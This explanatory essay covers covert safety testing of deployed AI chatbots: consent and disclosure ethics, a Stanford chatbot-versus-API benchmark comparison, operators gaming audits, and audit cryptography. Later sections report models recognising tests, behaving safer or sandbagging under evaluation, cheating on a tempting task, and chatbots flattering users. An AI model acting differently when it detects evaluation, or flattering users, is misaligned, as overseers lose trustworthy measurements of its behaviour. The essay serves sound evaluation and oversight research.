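# Covert Safety Testing of Deployed AI Services: Ethics, Consent and Disclosure

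## What covert testing of an AI service involves

Covert testing of an AI service means examining the service by using it as any customer would, without telling the company that runs it. Academics, journalists, consumer groups and regulators do this to learn such things as whether a chatbot reacts to signs that a user is a child, or how it answers someone in distress. Competitors do it too. Meta, for example, has run fake teenage accounts on rival companies' chatbots. The method predates chatbots. In one version, called a sock-puppet audit, social media researchers create synthetic user accounts and record what the platform shows them. According to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), most audits of real platforms have to treat the system as a black box, testing it only from outside, because the law limits access and platforms seldom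 cooperate.

A covert test of an AI service goes through an ordinary channel without the operator knowing that it is a test. The operator is the company that runs the service for users, whether or not it built the underlying model. An ordinary channel is any route open to every customer: the app, the website, or a paid connection such as an API (application programming interface), which lets software query the model. If the operator knows about the test beforehand, even without knowing every question, the test is announced. A persona account is one that a tester opens under an invented identity, such as a false name or age. Opening any account normally means accepting the terms of service, the contract that sets out what users may do.

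### One test from start to finish

One harmless example is *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether five popular chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity) would act on signs that a user was under 13. The privacy policies for all five bar children of that age, though Google makes an exception for accounts that a parent supervises. The team ran 1,050 separate chats over about a month in the winter of 2025–26. Their description of the method doesn't mention notifying the companies.

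Most covert tests begin with a user account. Posts on a social network are often public, but a chatbot's answers appear only to the person who asked, so an outside tester usually has to become a user to see them, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) points out. Signing up can require little information. In August 2025, PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reported that ChatGPT asked new users only for a birthdate showing that they were at least 13. Figueira and colleagues chose chatbots that answer people who have not logged in, because every chat had to start without any history and they would otherwise have needed more than a thousand accounts.

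Next, a script opened a private browser window and typed a message. Some messages stated an age ("i am 9 years old"). Others hinted at one through a second-grade sum or a question about a video game, with spelling typical of that age. After each message, the script asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. The script ended every chat by asking for a short poem about dogs, to check whether the chatbot was still answering.

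The reply a tester receives can depend on more than the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company checks conversations as they run using classifiers, which are models set up to detect particular kinds of rule-breaking. If a classifier flags a message, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the hidden text that tells the model how to behave, or in a narrow set of cases stop the reply altogether. It can also warn or close the account. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists nine layers between prompt and reply, including the routing of different accounts to different versions of a model, tools such as web search, and the processing of the finished answer. A covert test measures the whole system, so a tester who receives a refusal often cannot tell which layer produced it.

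The team then scored the replies using six labels, which included the age the chatbot guessed, its willingness to guess, whether it wrote in a childish style, whether it blocked the user and whether it suggested fetching a parent. Two researchers independently labelled a third of the chats by hand. Their agreement was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Google's Gemini 3 model labelled the rest, after matching the human labels 94% of the time on the hand-scored chats. This meant that a Google model graded a Google chatbot, among others, but the possible bias matters less because the central label, whether the chatbot stopped answering, left little room for judgement.

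Finally, Figueira and colleagues published their results. When a message stated the child's age, the chatbots estimated that the user was under 13 in 93% of checks in short chats and 99% in long ones. No chatbot blocked the user in any of the 720 chats with a supposed child, and a chatbot suggested involving a trusted adult in only two. The tests covered only users who had not logged in, so they don't show what the companies do with signed-in users, for whom they also hold a birthdate and a history. The researchers saw no ethical problem in the work. Because they had used no accounts and involved no real users, they concluded that they didn't need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that vets research on people. They also spaced out their requests to limit the load on the companies' servers.

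### Who stands behind the service

An AI service often involves several companies. Suppose a bank offers its customers an assistant built on Claude, which it accesses through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic developed the model, Amazon hosts it, and the bank is the operator. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises businesses in the bank's position to check users' prompts for harm before passing them to Claude, and, for stronger protection, to set up their own human review. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which Anthropic's automated systems watch for serious misuse, the activity logs can be kept in the customer's own cloud storage, and warnings go straight to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. If the bank used this scheme, a covert test that set off a warning would alert the bank's staff, and nobody at Anthropic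 would need to read it. With Anthropic's own consumer app, Anthropic is both the developer and the operator.

A tester can therefore inform some of these people and not others. A researcher might tell Anthropic about a test but not the bank. That test is still covert, because the operator does not know about it. Or the bank's head of compliance might commission a test without warning the review team. That test counts as announced, but the reviewer who opens the alert knows no more about it than in the first case, so notice to a company doesn't reliably show what its employees know.

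### Four degrees of concealment

Covert tests also differ in how much the tester hides. In the mildest tests, the tester hides only the purpose. For example, a librarian might ask a chatbot for the opening hours of twenty local branches and check the answers against the notices on the doors. She signs in under her own name, so the operator could look her up.

Testers who use anonymous accounts also withhold their names. Wang and colleagues opened eleven new anonymous accounts with three providers and gave the chatbots standard test questions, including school arithmetic. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of how chat websites leak information, used two accounts created solely for the research, a small number of prompts, and recordings of the researchers' own browser traffic.

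A tester who uses a false identity asserts something untrue. For example, a 35-year-old might sign up as a retired man of 78 and ask how to make a video call, to see whether the answer is condescending. Testers can also make the false claim in a message rather than a sign-up form. Figueira and colleagues had no accounts, but they used a false identity when they wrote "i am 9 years old".

Testers conceal the most when they pose as someone else in a made-up crisis. In a mild version, the tester poses as a student panicking the night before an exam, asks whom she could call, and checks whether the phone number in the reply exists. Published tests have gone much further. Vilcarino's *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (2025) describes a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed to ChatGPT as three 13-year-olds. One discussed self-harm and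 suicide, another eating disorders, and the third substance abuse, with twenty prepared prompts each. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that later in 2025 the same group and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys to test ten chatbots in 18 scenarios that simulated the planning of violence.

A feigned crisis is a separate category because people may respond to it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that adult users can nominate a friend or relative for the company to alert. Automated monitors flag conversations that suggest a serious risk of self-harm, a small trained team reviews them, and OpenAI tries to complete each review within an hour. An invented user has no trusted contact unless the tester nominates one, so the test is most likely to reach a reviewer, who then spends time on somebody who does not exist. A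 feigned threat against others could also reach the police, because OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* commits the company to notifying them of imminent and credible risks. The officers would be third parties, affected by the test without running it or operating the service.

### Silence and pretence

The four degrees form a scale, but there is a moral break in the middle, because creating a false belief takes more justifying than staying silent. A shop does not ask customers why they buy its bread, and a customer who keeps her reasons to herself does not change what the shopkeeper believes. The librarian is in the same position. If the operator assumes that all its users are ordinary customers, it made that assumption on its own. A tester who enters a false age creates a false belief, usually so that the operator's systems will act on it, for example by applying or omitting the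 protections meant for teenagers.

The distinction between staying silent and saying something false has exceptions on both sides. Silence can wrong someone who was entitled to be told, and a tester who accepts terms of service that forbid testing, then tests, has at least broken a promise. A false statement may do no harm if nobody relies on it. Some researchers observe the distinction anyway. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) describes AI agents that examined data brokers' websites for manipulative design. Judging by their ethics statement, the researchers did not announce the audit, but they refused to disguise their software. When a site's bot check stopped it, they recorded a failure and did not try to get around the check. They accepted that this limited how much of the field they could cover.

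### Audits, red teams and attackers

In an announced audit, the operator knows that testers are coming, so it can prepare and can give them access and documents that no customer gets. Red teaming is an authorised attempt to make a system fail, and when the operator invites it, the operator chooses the team. Invited testing can work well. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic brought in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to find out when Claude might give outdated information, and afterwards added a banner that sent users to an authoritative source. But Shayne Longpre and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2024, observed that only a fairly small group of researchers, picked by the companies, had legal authorisation to probe deployed models for safety failures. Independent covert testing doesn't depend on being picked by the company,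 and it examines the product as customers receive it.

Covert testing can look the same to an operator as malicious probing, because a tester and an attacker may send identical prompts. The tester asks a forbidden question to learn whether the service will answer, then records the result and reports any failure, whereas the attacker wants the answer itself. They differ in what they do after the service responds, which the operator cannot see.

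Computer security has long had to deal with testers and attackers making the same requests. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes an "asymmetry problem" in which a filter that examines only the submitted material cannot judge who submitted it, since someone investigating a break-in may submit the same attack code as the person who committed it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the plainer example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from a programmer planning to fix them or from someone hoping to exploit them. Asking users about their motives does not resolve the ambiguity, because attackers can claim to be testers, and *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* cites evidence that models can be fooled by this claim.

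Keeping more data does not necessarily help an honest tester. Anthropic began keeping traffic for 30 days with its Fable 5 model because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, in a pattern that is visible only in stored records. Careful research can produce a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues ran every question five times and rotated the trials among their accounts, for sound statistical reasons. If their questions had been about weapons instead of arithmetic, an analyst reading the logs would have had good reason to be alarmed.

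An operator can adjust how strictly it screens requests, but this affects both attackers and testers. Suppose its classifier scores each request and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attackers, but also more testers wherever the two groups' scores overlap. Identical requests get identical scores, so no threshold can separate them. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an authorised project in which, midway through, a component that wrote test prompts began refusing work it had done the week before. The model's provider had changed its safety classifier, although nobody had changed the project's code. The provider acknowledged that its new filter, which blocked the targeted technique in over 99% of cases, also flagged harmless requests more often.

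Information about the person distinguishes researchers from attackers. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes how the company checks applicants' identity and intended use before granting wider access for security work. Covert testers can't use this process, because applying would tell the operator who is testing and why. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent third parties could help identify researchers, either in advance or after a suspension, as part of a safe harbour (a promise or law that protects testers who meet stated conditions). Without such an arrangement, an operator that suspends an honest tester may be acting reasonably on the evidence it has.

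### Three questions

Disputes over covert tests concern ethical review, consent and disclosure, and ordinary research on people offers a comparison. For *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), researchers had volunteers talk to a chatbot that was following a hidden incentive. A review board approved the deception, the volunteers consented to the procedure beforehand, and the researchers debriefed them at the end by explaining what had been concealed. A covert test of a commercial chatbot usually has none of these safeguards, on the ground that its subject is a product.

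The first question about a covert test is whether it deceives anyone. A false age typed into an AI service may mislead nobody, or it may mislead a reviewer who reads it later. The second is whose consent the tester needs. The operator, the developer and the reviewers have different things to lose, and asking the operator turns a covert test into an announced one. The third is what the tester owes afterwards, and to whom. The operator may want the prompts and time to make repairs before publication, while a reviewer who handled an invented emergency may want to know that nobody was in danger.

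## The Stanford comparison of chatbots with their APIs

An API suits testers far better than a chatbot does. A script can send thousands of questions through an API without operating a browser, and the tester can control settings that the chatbot hides. If a model behaved the same way in both places, few testers would need chatbot accounts, and some of the disputes over those accounts would disappear.

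Companies have often replied that their chatbots differ from their APIs. In January 2024 the news organisation Proof News, with experts who included election officials, put voting questions to five models through their APIs. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that most raters judged about half the answers inaccurate. Meta and Google responded that their consumer chatbots would be a better guide. Reporters therefore tried six questions on the chatbots for Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, and some answers improved. Asked whether a Texan could vote in a MAGA hat, GPT-4 had answered yes through the API, while ChatGPT correctly answered that Texas bans clothing promoting a candidate within 100 feet of a polling place. But the reporters had tested GPT-4 in January and ChatGPT 3.5 some weeks later, so the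 better answer could as easily have come from the change of model or the later date as from the chatbot.

Wang and colleagues, at Stanford, ran a much more careful comparison in 2026.

### The design

The team studied seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT; Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. They drew questions from nine benchmarks, which are standard question sets with agreed answers. Six cover general ability, such as school science, arithmetic and common sense. The other three cover faults that a company might try to correct in its product: social stereotyping (BBQ), errors on expert facts (AA-Omniscience) and a tendency to side with whoever is asking (AITA). The six general benchmarks contain 28,659 questions, too many to enter repeatedly into a chat window, so the team used a published selection of 858.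 They added 200 prompts from each of the other three benchmarks, for a total of 1,458. Between 6 March and 24 May 2026 they sent every prompt five times to each chatbot and five times to the matching API.

Timing was one risk to the comparison, because companies change their models without notice. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested one API model twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. To reduce this risk, Wang and colleagues' software held each prompt until every chatbot and API session was ready, then sent it to all of them within seconds.

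They also tried to keep conditions the same across sessions. All requests came from one network, and all accounts with a given company had the same subscription. They turned off memory and chat history and started each run in a new browser profile. They disabled web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no setting for this, so they began every Gemini prompt with a request not to search, which is a weaker control because the model could still search. They converted all answers to plain text before scoring them.

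### How far the answers differed

The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the chatbots on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6 points. They were also more consistent. Two runs of the same question agreed (both right or both wrong) 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the chatbot. All seven systems showed both differences.

| System | API lead in accuracy (points) | API lead in agreement between runs (points) | Benchmark with the largest API lead in accuracy |
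|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 3.9 | Common misconceptions (8.7) |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 5.6 | Working out what a sentence refers to (19.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | Siding with the asker (28.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 | Siding with the asker (10.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 | Siding with the asker (11.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast | 4.3 | 1.1 | Siding with the asker (19.0) |
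| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 1.9 | 1.6 | Siding with the asker (7.8) |

The gap varied widely between benchmarks. It was 0.3 points on school science, too small to distinguish from chance, and 11.9 points on AITA, which uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of 100 posts has a twin with the roles reversed, so a model that tells both posters they did nothing wrong is agreeing with whoever asks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% through the chatbot, so a tester who relied on the API would have found about half the chatbot's rate. The average gap across the eight benchmarks other than AITA is about 2.4 points.

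Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 showed a statistically significant gap, and the chatbot did better than the API in two of those. Both involved GPT 5.3 Instant, which scored about 3 points higher in ChatGPT on a sentence-completion test and 2.5 points higher on a stereotyping test. The stereotyping gap reversed a ranking, because GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but lower in ChatGPT.

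Wang and colleagues liken the effect of switching from API to chatbot to "downgrading a full model version", which is misleading. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 5.0 points lower in the chatbot than through the API. They compare this loss with the difference between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant, both through the API, which averaged 4.5 points per benchmark regardless of which model scored higher. The sizes are similar, but the newer Instant model scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks, so downgrading would have raised most of the scores.

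### Trying to imitate the chatbot

Testers would still have little need for chatbot accounts if they could make the API behave like the chatbot by changing its settings. The team tried this in two ways, first by adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden system prompts for five of the systems. The API's answers became about as inconsistent as the chatbots', which suggests that hidden instructions account for some of the inconsistency. But the prompts did not reliably bring the API's scores closer to the chatbots'. GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91% on sentence completion in ChatGPT and 88% through the API, but adding the prompt lowered the API score to 63%. The researchers acknowledge that the copies may have been incomplete or out of date.

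The researchers then varied how randomly four of the models chose their words and how much they reasoned before answering. Changing the randomness did not significantly affect accuracy in any of eight tests, and changing the amount of reasoning did so in only one of eight. These tests used only two benchmarks, on which the same models' chatbot and API scores had differed by an average of 2.4 points. The researchers did not test the settings on AITA, where the gap was largest, so the settings might still explain part of that gap.

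Wang and colleagues also compared three accounts with each company and found statistically indistinguishable scores on the stereotyping test, although ChatGPT's ranged from 90.7% to 93.9%, a spread almost as wide as the study's headline gap. The hour and day of collection explained almost none of the variation in scores. The researchers write in the main text that they opened a new chat for every question, but in an appendix they describe asking all 200 stereotyping questions in a single session. They reran that benchmark on two systems with a new chat for each question and got nearly the same scores, so the discrepancy probably had little effect on those results.

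### Which model answered

Nobody outside the companies can confirm that a chatbot and its API run the same model, because companies don't generally reveal which checkpoint (the exact saved version of a model) produced a given reply. Wang and colleagues matched each chatbot to an API model using the name on the screen, the company's documentation and its release announcements. If OpenAI ran a slightly different GPT 5.4 in ChatGPT, some of the gap between ChatGPT and the API would come from the model rather than the filters, instructions and other software around it.

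The study therefore cannot show which part of Anthropic's chatbot made Haiku more inclined to flatter, and a company that wanted to fix the fault would have to look for the cause itself. The practical finding still holds, because users get the chatbot's responses, and an API score was an unreliable guide to those responses, whether the difference came from a filter or a different checkpoint.

The chatbots in the study also differed somewhat from what most people use. The accounts were paid, ChatGPT's were on its Enterprise plan, and memory was off, so the chatbots had no personal history to draw on. In an earlier paper, *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users put benchmark questions to their own ChatGPT and Gemini accounts, and argued that personalisation fundamentally changes how models behave. Ho and Koyejo also co-wrote the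 Stanford paper, with a different Wang. A new account with no history is closer to ordinary use than an API is, but it cannot show how a chatbot responds to someone who has used it for a year.

### When a company says the tester used the wrong version

Companies often respond to bad API results by suggesting that their chatbots have extra protections, which is sometimes true. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 twenty-turn conversations in which another AI model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusion. Assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand, using new paid accounts, and the team repeated the conversations through the API. The older model, GPT-4o, showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and ChatGPT did somewhat worse than the API.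 Each condition had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, but the GPT-4o gap was large.

Other results also challenge the assumption that chatbots are safer than their APIs. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compared seven models on psychological questionnaires and, to its authors' surprise, found less hostility through the API than through the chatbot. A tester therefore can't correct an API result by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

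The argument arose again before the 2026 US midterm elections, after a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found Claude's answers to voting questions wrong or outdated a third of the time. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, Anthropic objected that part of the research had used an API, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

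All three Claude models scored lower in the chatbot than through the API, so the Stanford results give no general reason to expect better answers from the chatbot. Still, Anthropic had a point about one safeguard. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration* quotes the company as saying that Claude.ai shows a banner directing people with voting questions to a trusted source. A test through the API would miss the banner, as would the Stanford method, which stripped such elements from the page before scoring. A tester has to look at the whole screen to judge whether a voter would have been misled.

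### The load on the companies

The researchers tested the chatbots by running software on live commercial services. They used anonymous accounts but describe no invented ages or life stories. They had no contact with real users and collected no sensitive data. The most direct burden on the companies was computing. Sending 1,458 prompts five times to seven chatbots makes 51,030 queries, of which 14,580 went to ChatGPT. The extra checks added at most about 8,400. A 2025 news report that the team cites put ChatGPT's traffic at 2.5 billion prompts a day, or about 29,000 a second. At that rate, the experiment and its checks amounted to less than one second of ChatGPT's traffic, spread over almost three months and sent through paid accounts.

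The team also capped its queries at 150 in any three hours and stopped for two hours whenever it hit a company's own rate limit. The cap must have applied to each account or session, because ChatGPT received 7,650 of the benchmark questions in five days in March, and a project-wide cap would have allowed only 6,000. The cap was partly a courtesy, but the researchers say they also wanted to avoid setting off the companies' bot detection, so it was partly a way of going unnoticed. When a company blocked the automation, the team's software ended the session.

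The cap made little practical difference to a company of OpenAI's size, but a small operator could badly need one. Suppose a county library runs a chatbot that answers 500 questions a day. Running the Stanford questions on it five times would take 7,290 queries, about two weeks of its normal traffic. If the library paid its supplier for each query, it would also pay for the test. A considerate tester would set the cap according to the operator's size, and might ask far fewer questions.

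The researchers were less thorough about the companies' rules. They acknowledge that terms of service may restrict browser automation, even for research, but treat this mainly as an obstacle to repeating the work. They don't say whether their own data collection complied. They also released their software with advice to obey the applicable terms, but anyone who follows that advice can't use the software where the terms forbid automation.

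### The comparison the study did not make

Wang and colleagues give testers a good reason to use the chatbot itself rather than its API, especially to study how it responds to people who confide in it, but no reason to keep the test secret. They do not report telling the companies about either the chatbot tests or the API tests, so secrecy cannot explain the difference between the two sets of results. Measuring the effect of secrecy would require a third set of runs, with the same questions put to the same chatbots after telling the companies.

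The team could have told OpenAI about the test without revealing much and still run it through the same chatbot. It could have said that academics would put about 15,000 standard benchmark questions to ChatGPT during the spring, without naming the five accounts or listing the questions. Notice would have distorted the scores only if OpenAI had identified the test traffic and treated it differently, or had adjusted the whole service for the test. A tester who wants to justify giving no notice needs evidence that operators do such things.

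## When a company or a model recognises the test

Some companies have made products that behave differently during tests than in ordinary use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official laboratory emissions test from signs such as a motionless steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls at full strength only during the test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to Volkswagen cars, drove them on ordinary roads and measured far more nitrogen oxides than the rules allowed. They published the results in 2014, and in 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

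The case supports a general argument that covert tests are sometimes necessary. A company that can recognise a test can behave well while it lasts, and the tester then learns little about what customers get. To find that out, the tester has to hide from the company which requests belong to the test. The argument justifies a particular covert test only if the company or its model could recognise an announced test and would probably act differently, and if no more open method would yield the same information.

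Volkswagen's software could recognise the laboratory test because it followed a fixed, published routine. The software failed to recognise the researchers' test because driving in traffic was unpredictable, and the researchers needed no false identity to run it. Even with advance notice, Volkswagen could hardly have altered the cars in time if they had come from private owners. An AI operator could respond more easily because it receives every request itself and can change the service the same day.

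### Meta's Ad Library

Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had changed what examiners would find in its Ad Library, a tool that lets regulators and researchers search the advertisements on its platforms. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for while investigating scam advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams that came up in Japan. The company avoided a crackdown without paying to verify advertisements systematically.

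The deletions protected people who would have fallen for those scams, but the regulators' searches no longer measured how common scams were. If 1,000 scam advertisements were running and the regulators' search terms would have found 50, then after Meta deleted those 50, the regulators would have found none while 950 kept running.

Meta needed no advance notice to do this because it could see how people used its own tool, so an unannounced test is not always secret. The regulators could have changed their search terms often, or asked a sample of Japanese users to send in the advertisements they saw, without inventing a persona. The case is better evidence for keeping test questions secret than for concealing who is asking them.

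### Models that recognise tests

An AI model can also recognise a test without help from the company. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes how a model might exploit it by underperforming on tests of its abilities or by presenting itself as safer and more cooperative than it is.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI released in June 2026. They collected GPT-5.2's outputs from real ChatGPT conversations, from a simulation that replayed real conversations, and from six groups of conventional tests. They showed each complete conversation to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or a test. Monitoring models also searched GPT-5.2's private reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test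 (a test of whether a model pursues the intended goals) and, separately, for any reasoning about oversight.

| Source of the conversations | Judged a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning considered oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
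| Tests for gaming the scoring | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The simple average of the first column for the six conventional groups is 99.72%. That figure measures how well a model can identify a test when asked, not how often it does so unprompted while working. GPT-5.2 could identify every SWE-Bench task as a test when asked, yet its reasoning never mentioned an alignment test while it was doing the tasks. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, also separate a model's ability to recognise a test from its propensity to do so unprompted in their *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which cast four models as research assistants inside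 an AI company.

The copy of GPT-5.2 that acted as judge relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real traffic largely involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. An operator that gave special treatment to everything that looked like a test would also give it to about one in nineteen ordinary conversations.

Newer models seem to think more often about whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving systems are weakening. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). This figure can't be compared with GPT-5.2's rates to show a trend, because it comes from one kind of test and because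 considering the possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

### Whether recognition changes the result

Evaluation awareness matters to a tester only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence for that is thinner. A forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a task built to tempt models into cheating. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one sentence that identified the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and its author calls it very tentative, but a fall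 as large as Fable 5.2's would make a worrying model look fairly honest.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal states. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The figure could be 43% whether the model became more careful or more reckless under test.

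Recognising a test can make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation made it do much better if the stated purpose was correct and much worse if it was wrong. The models apparently did badly in the tests partly because they guessed the wrong purpose.

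These findings are a reason not to tell the model a test's purpose, but they aren't in themselves a reason to keep the test from the company, because the model doesn't see the company's correspondence. A model could easily recognise the exam-style questions in the Stanford study as a test even if nobody had told the company. If a test's prompts read like ordinary conversation, the company could approve every detail and its model would still have nothing to recognise, unless someone added a hint to the system prompt. Testers who worry that the model will recognise a test therefore need realistic prompts (whether deceiving a model is wrong is a separate question). Keeping the test secret from the company needs a different justification, namely that the company might interfere.

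### How few answers an operator has to change

Godinot and colleagues calculate how much interference it would take to mislead an auditor. They consider a system that gives yes-or-no answers, such as a bank's model for approving loans, and an auditor who checks whether it treats two groups alike. A dishonest operator leaves the model unchanged for customers but alters some of the answers it sends to the auditor.

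The auditor measures the demographic parity gap, *d*, which is one group's approval rate minus the other's. The auditor sets a tolerance, ε, and fails the system if the gap exceeds it in either direction. For example, an auditor might submit 200 applications from men and 200 from women. If the bank's model approves 100 of the men (50%) and 78 of the women (39%), *d* is 0.11, and the bank fails if ε is 0.10.

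To pass, the bank can turn two of the women's rejections into approvals. That makes 80 approvals out of 200, or 40%, and the gap is exactly 0.10. Each altered answer changes one group's approval rate by 1 divided by the size of that group, so alterations in the smaller group have the larger effect. If n_min is the size of the smaller group, one alteration can narrow the gap by at most 1/n_min. The number of alterations must therefore be at least

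(|*d*| − ε) × n_min,

rounded up to a whole number. Here it is 0.01 × 200 = 2. Lopsided groups make cheating cheaper still. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, hiding an excess of 0.10 would take four alterations, against 20 with equal groups.

An auditor can set traps by including questions to which it already knows the system's true answer. Godinot and colleagues call these canaries. If the operator alters *m* of *n* answers without knowing which questions are canaries, it alters any given canary with probability *m*/*n*. Some canaries may give themselves away, so the formula includes *q*, the probability that one goes unrecognised. The chance that a canary exposes the operator is then *qm*/*n*, the chance that it does not is 1 − *qm*/*n*, and the chance that at least one of *k* canaries does is

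1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*.

In an audit of 400 questions with 20 canaries, none of them recognisable (*q* = 1), the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching the bank if it alters two answers (1 − 0.995^20). If it alters 20, the chance is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). To have the same 64% chance of catching two alterations, the auditor would need about 205 canaries, more than half the audit. With 20 canaries, if the bank could recognise one in five, the chance of catching 20 alterations would drop to 56%.

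The calculation shows how easily a known set of questions can mislead an auditor, but not that any particular operator would cheat. To conclude that one would, the auditor would need evidence about that operator, such as a record like Meta's in Japan.

### Questions the operator cannot pick out

The remedy that Godinot and colleagues propose is an announced test in which the operator doesn't learn which questions count. It has four steps:

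1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large pool of questions, say 2,000 loan applications.
2. The operator runs its model on all of them and stores the answers privately. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from the complete set of answers, so that the auditor can detect any later change.
3. The auditor picks 400 of the 2,000 at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones it has taken.
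4. The auditor calculates the gap from the 400 answers and passes or fails the system.

Step 3 uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval. As a simplified example, suppose the operator holds four answers, 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the last. The auditor sends four encrypted numbers, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which the operator can't read. The encryption still allows arithmetic, so the operator multiplies each answer by the matching number, adds up the results and returns the encrypted total. The auditor decrypts it and gets 1, the last answer. With a table of one gibibyte, far larger than 2,000 yes-or-no answers would need, a retrieval took 0.12 seconds. The operator gains some protection too, since the auditor sees no more of its answers than in an ordinary audit.

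A dishonest operator now has to alter answers throughout the pool, and enough of them to survive an unlucky draw. The main theorem gives a number of alterations that is enough to pass with probability at least 1 − δ, if the operator chooses them well:

(|d_C| − ε + γ) × N_min, where γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min).

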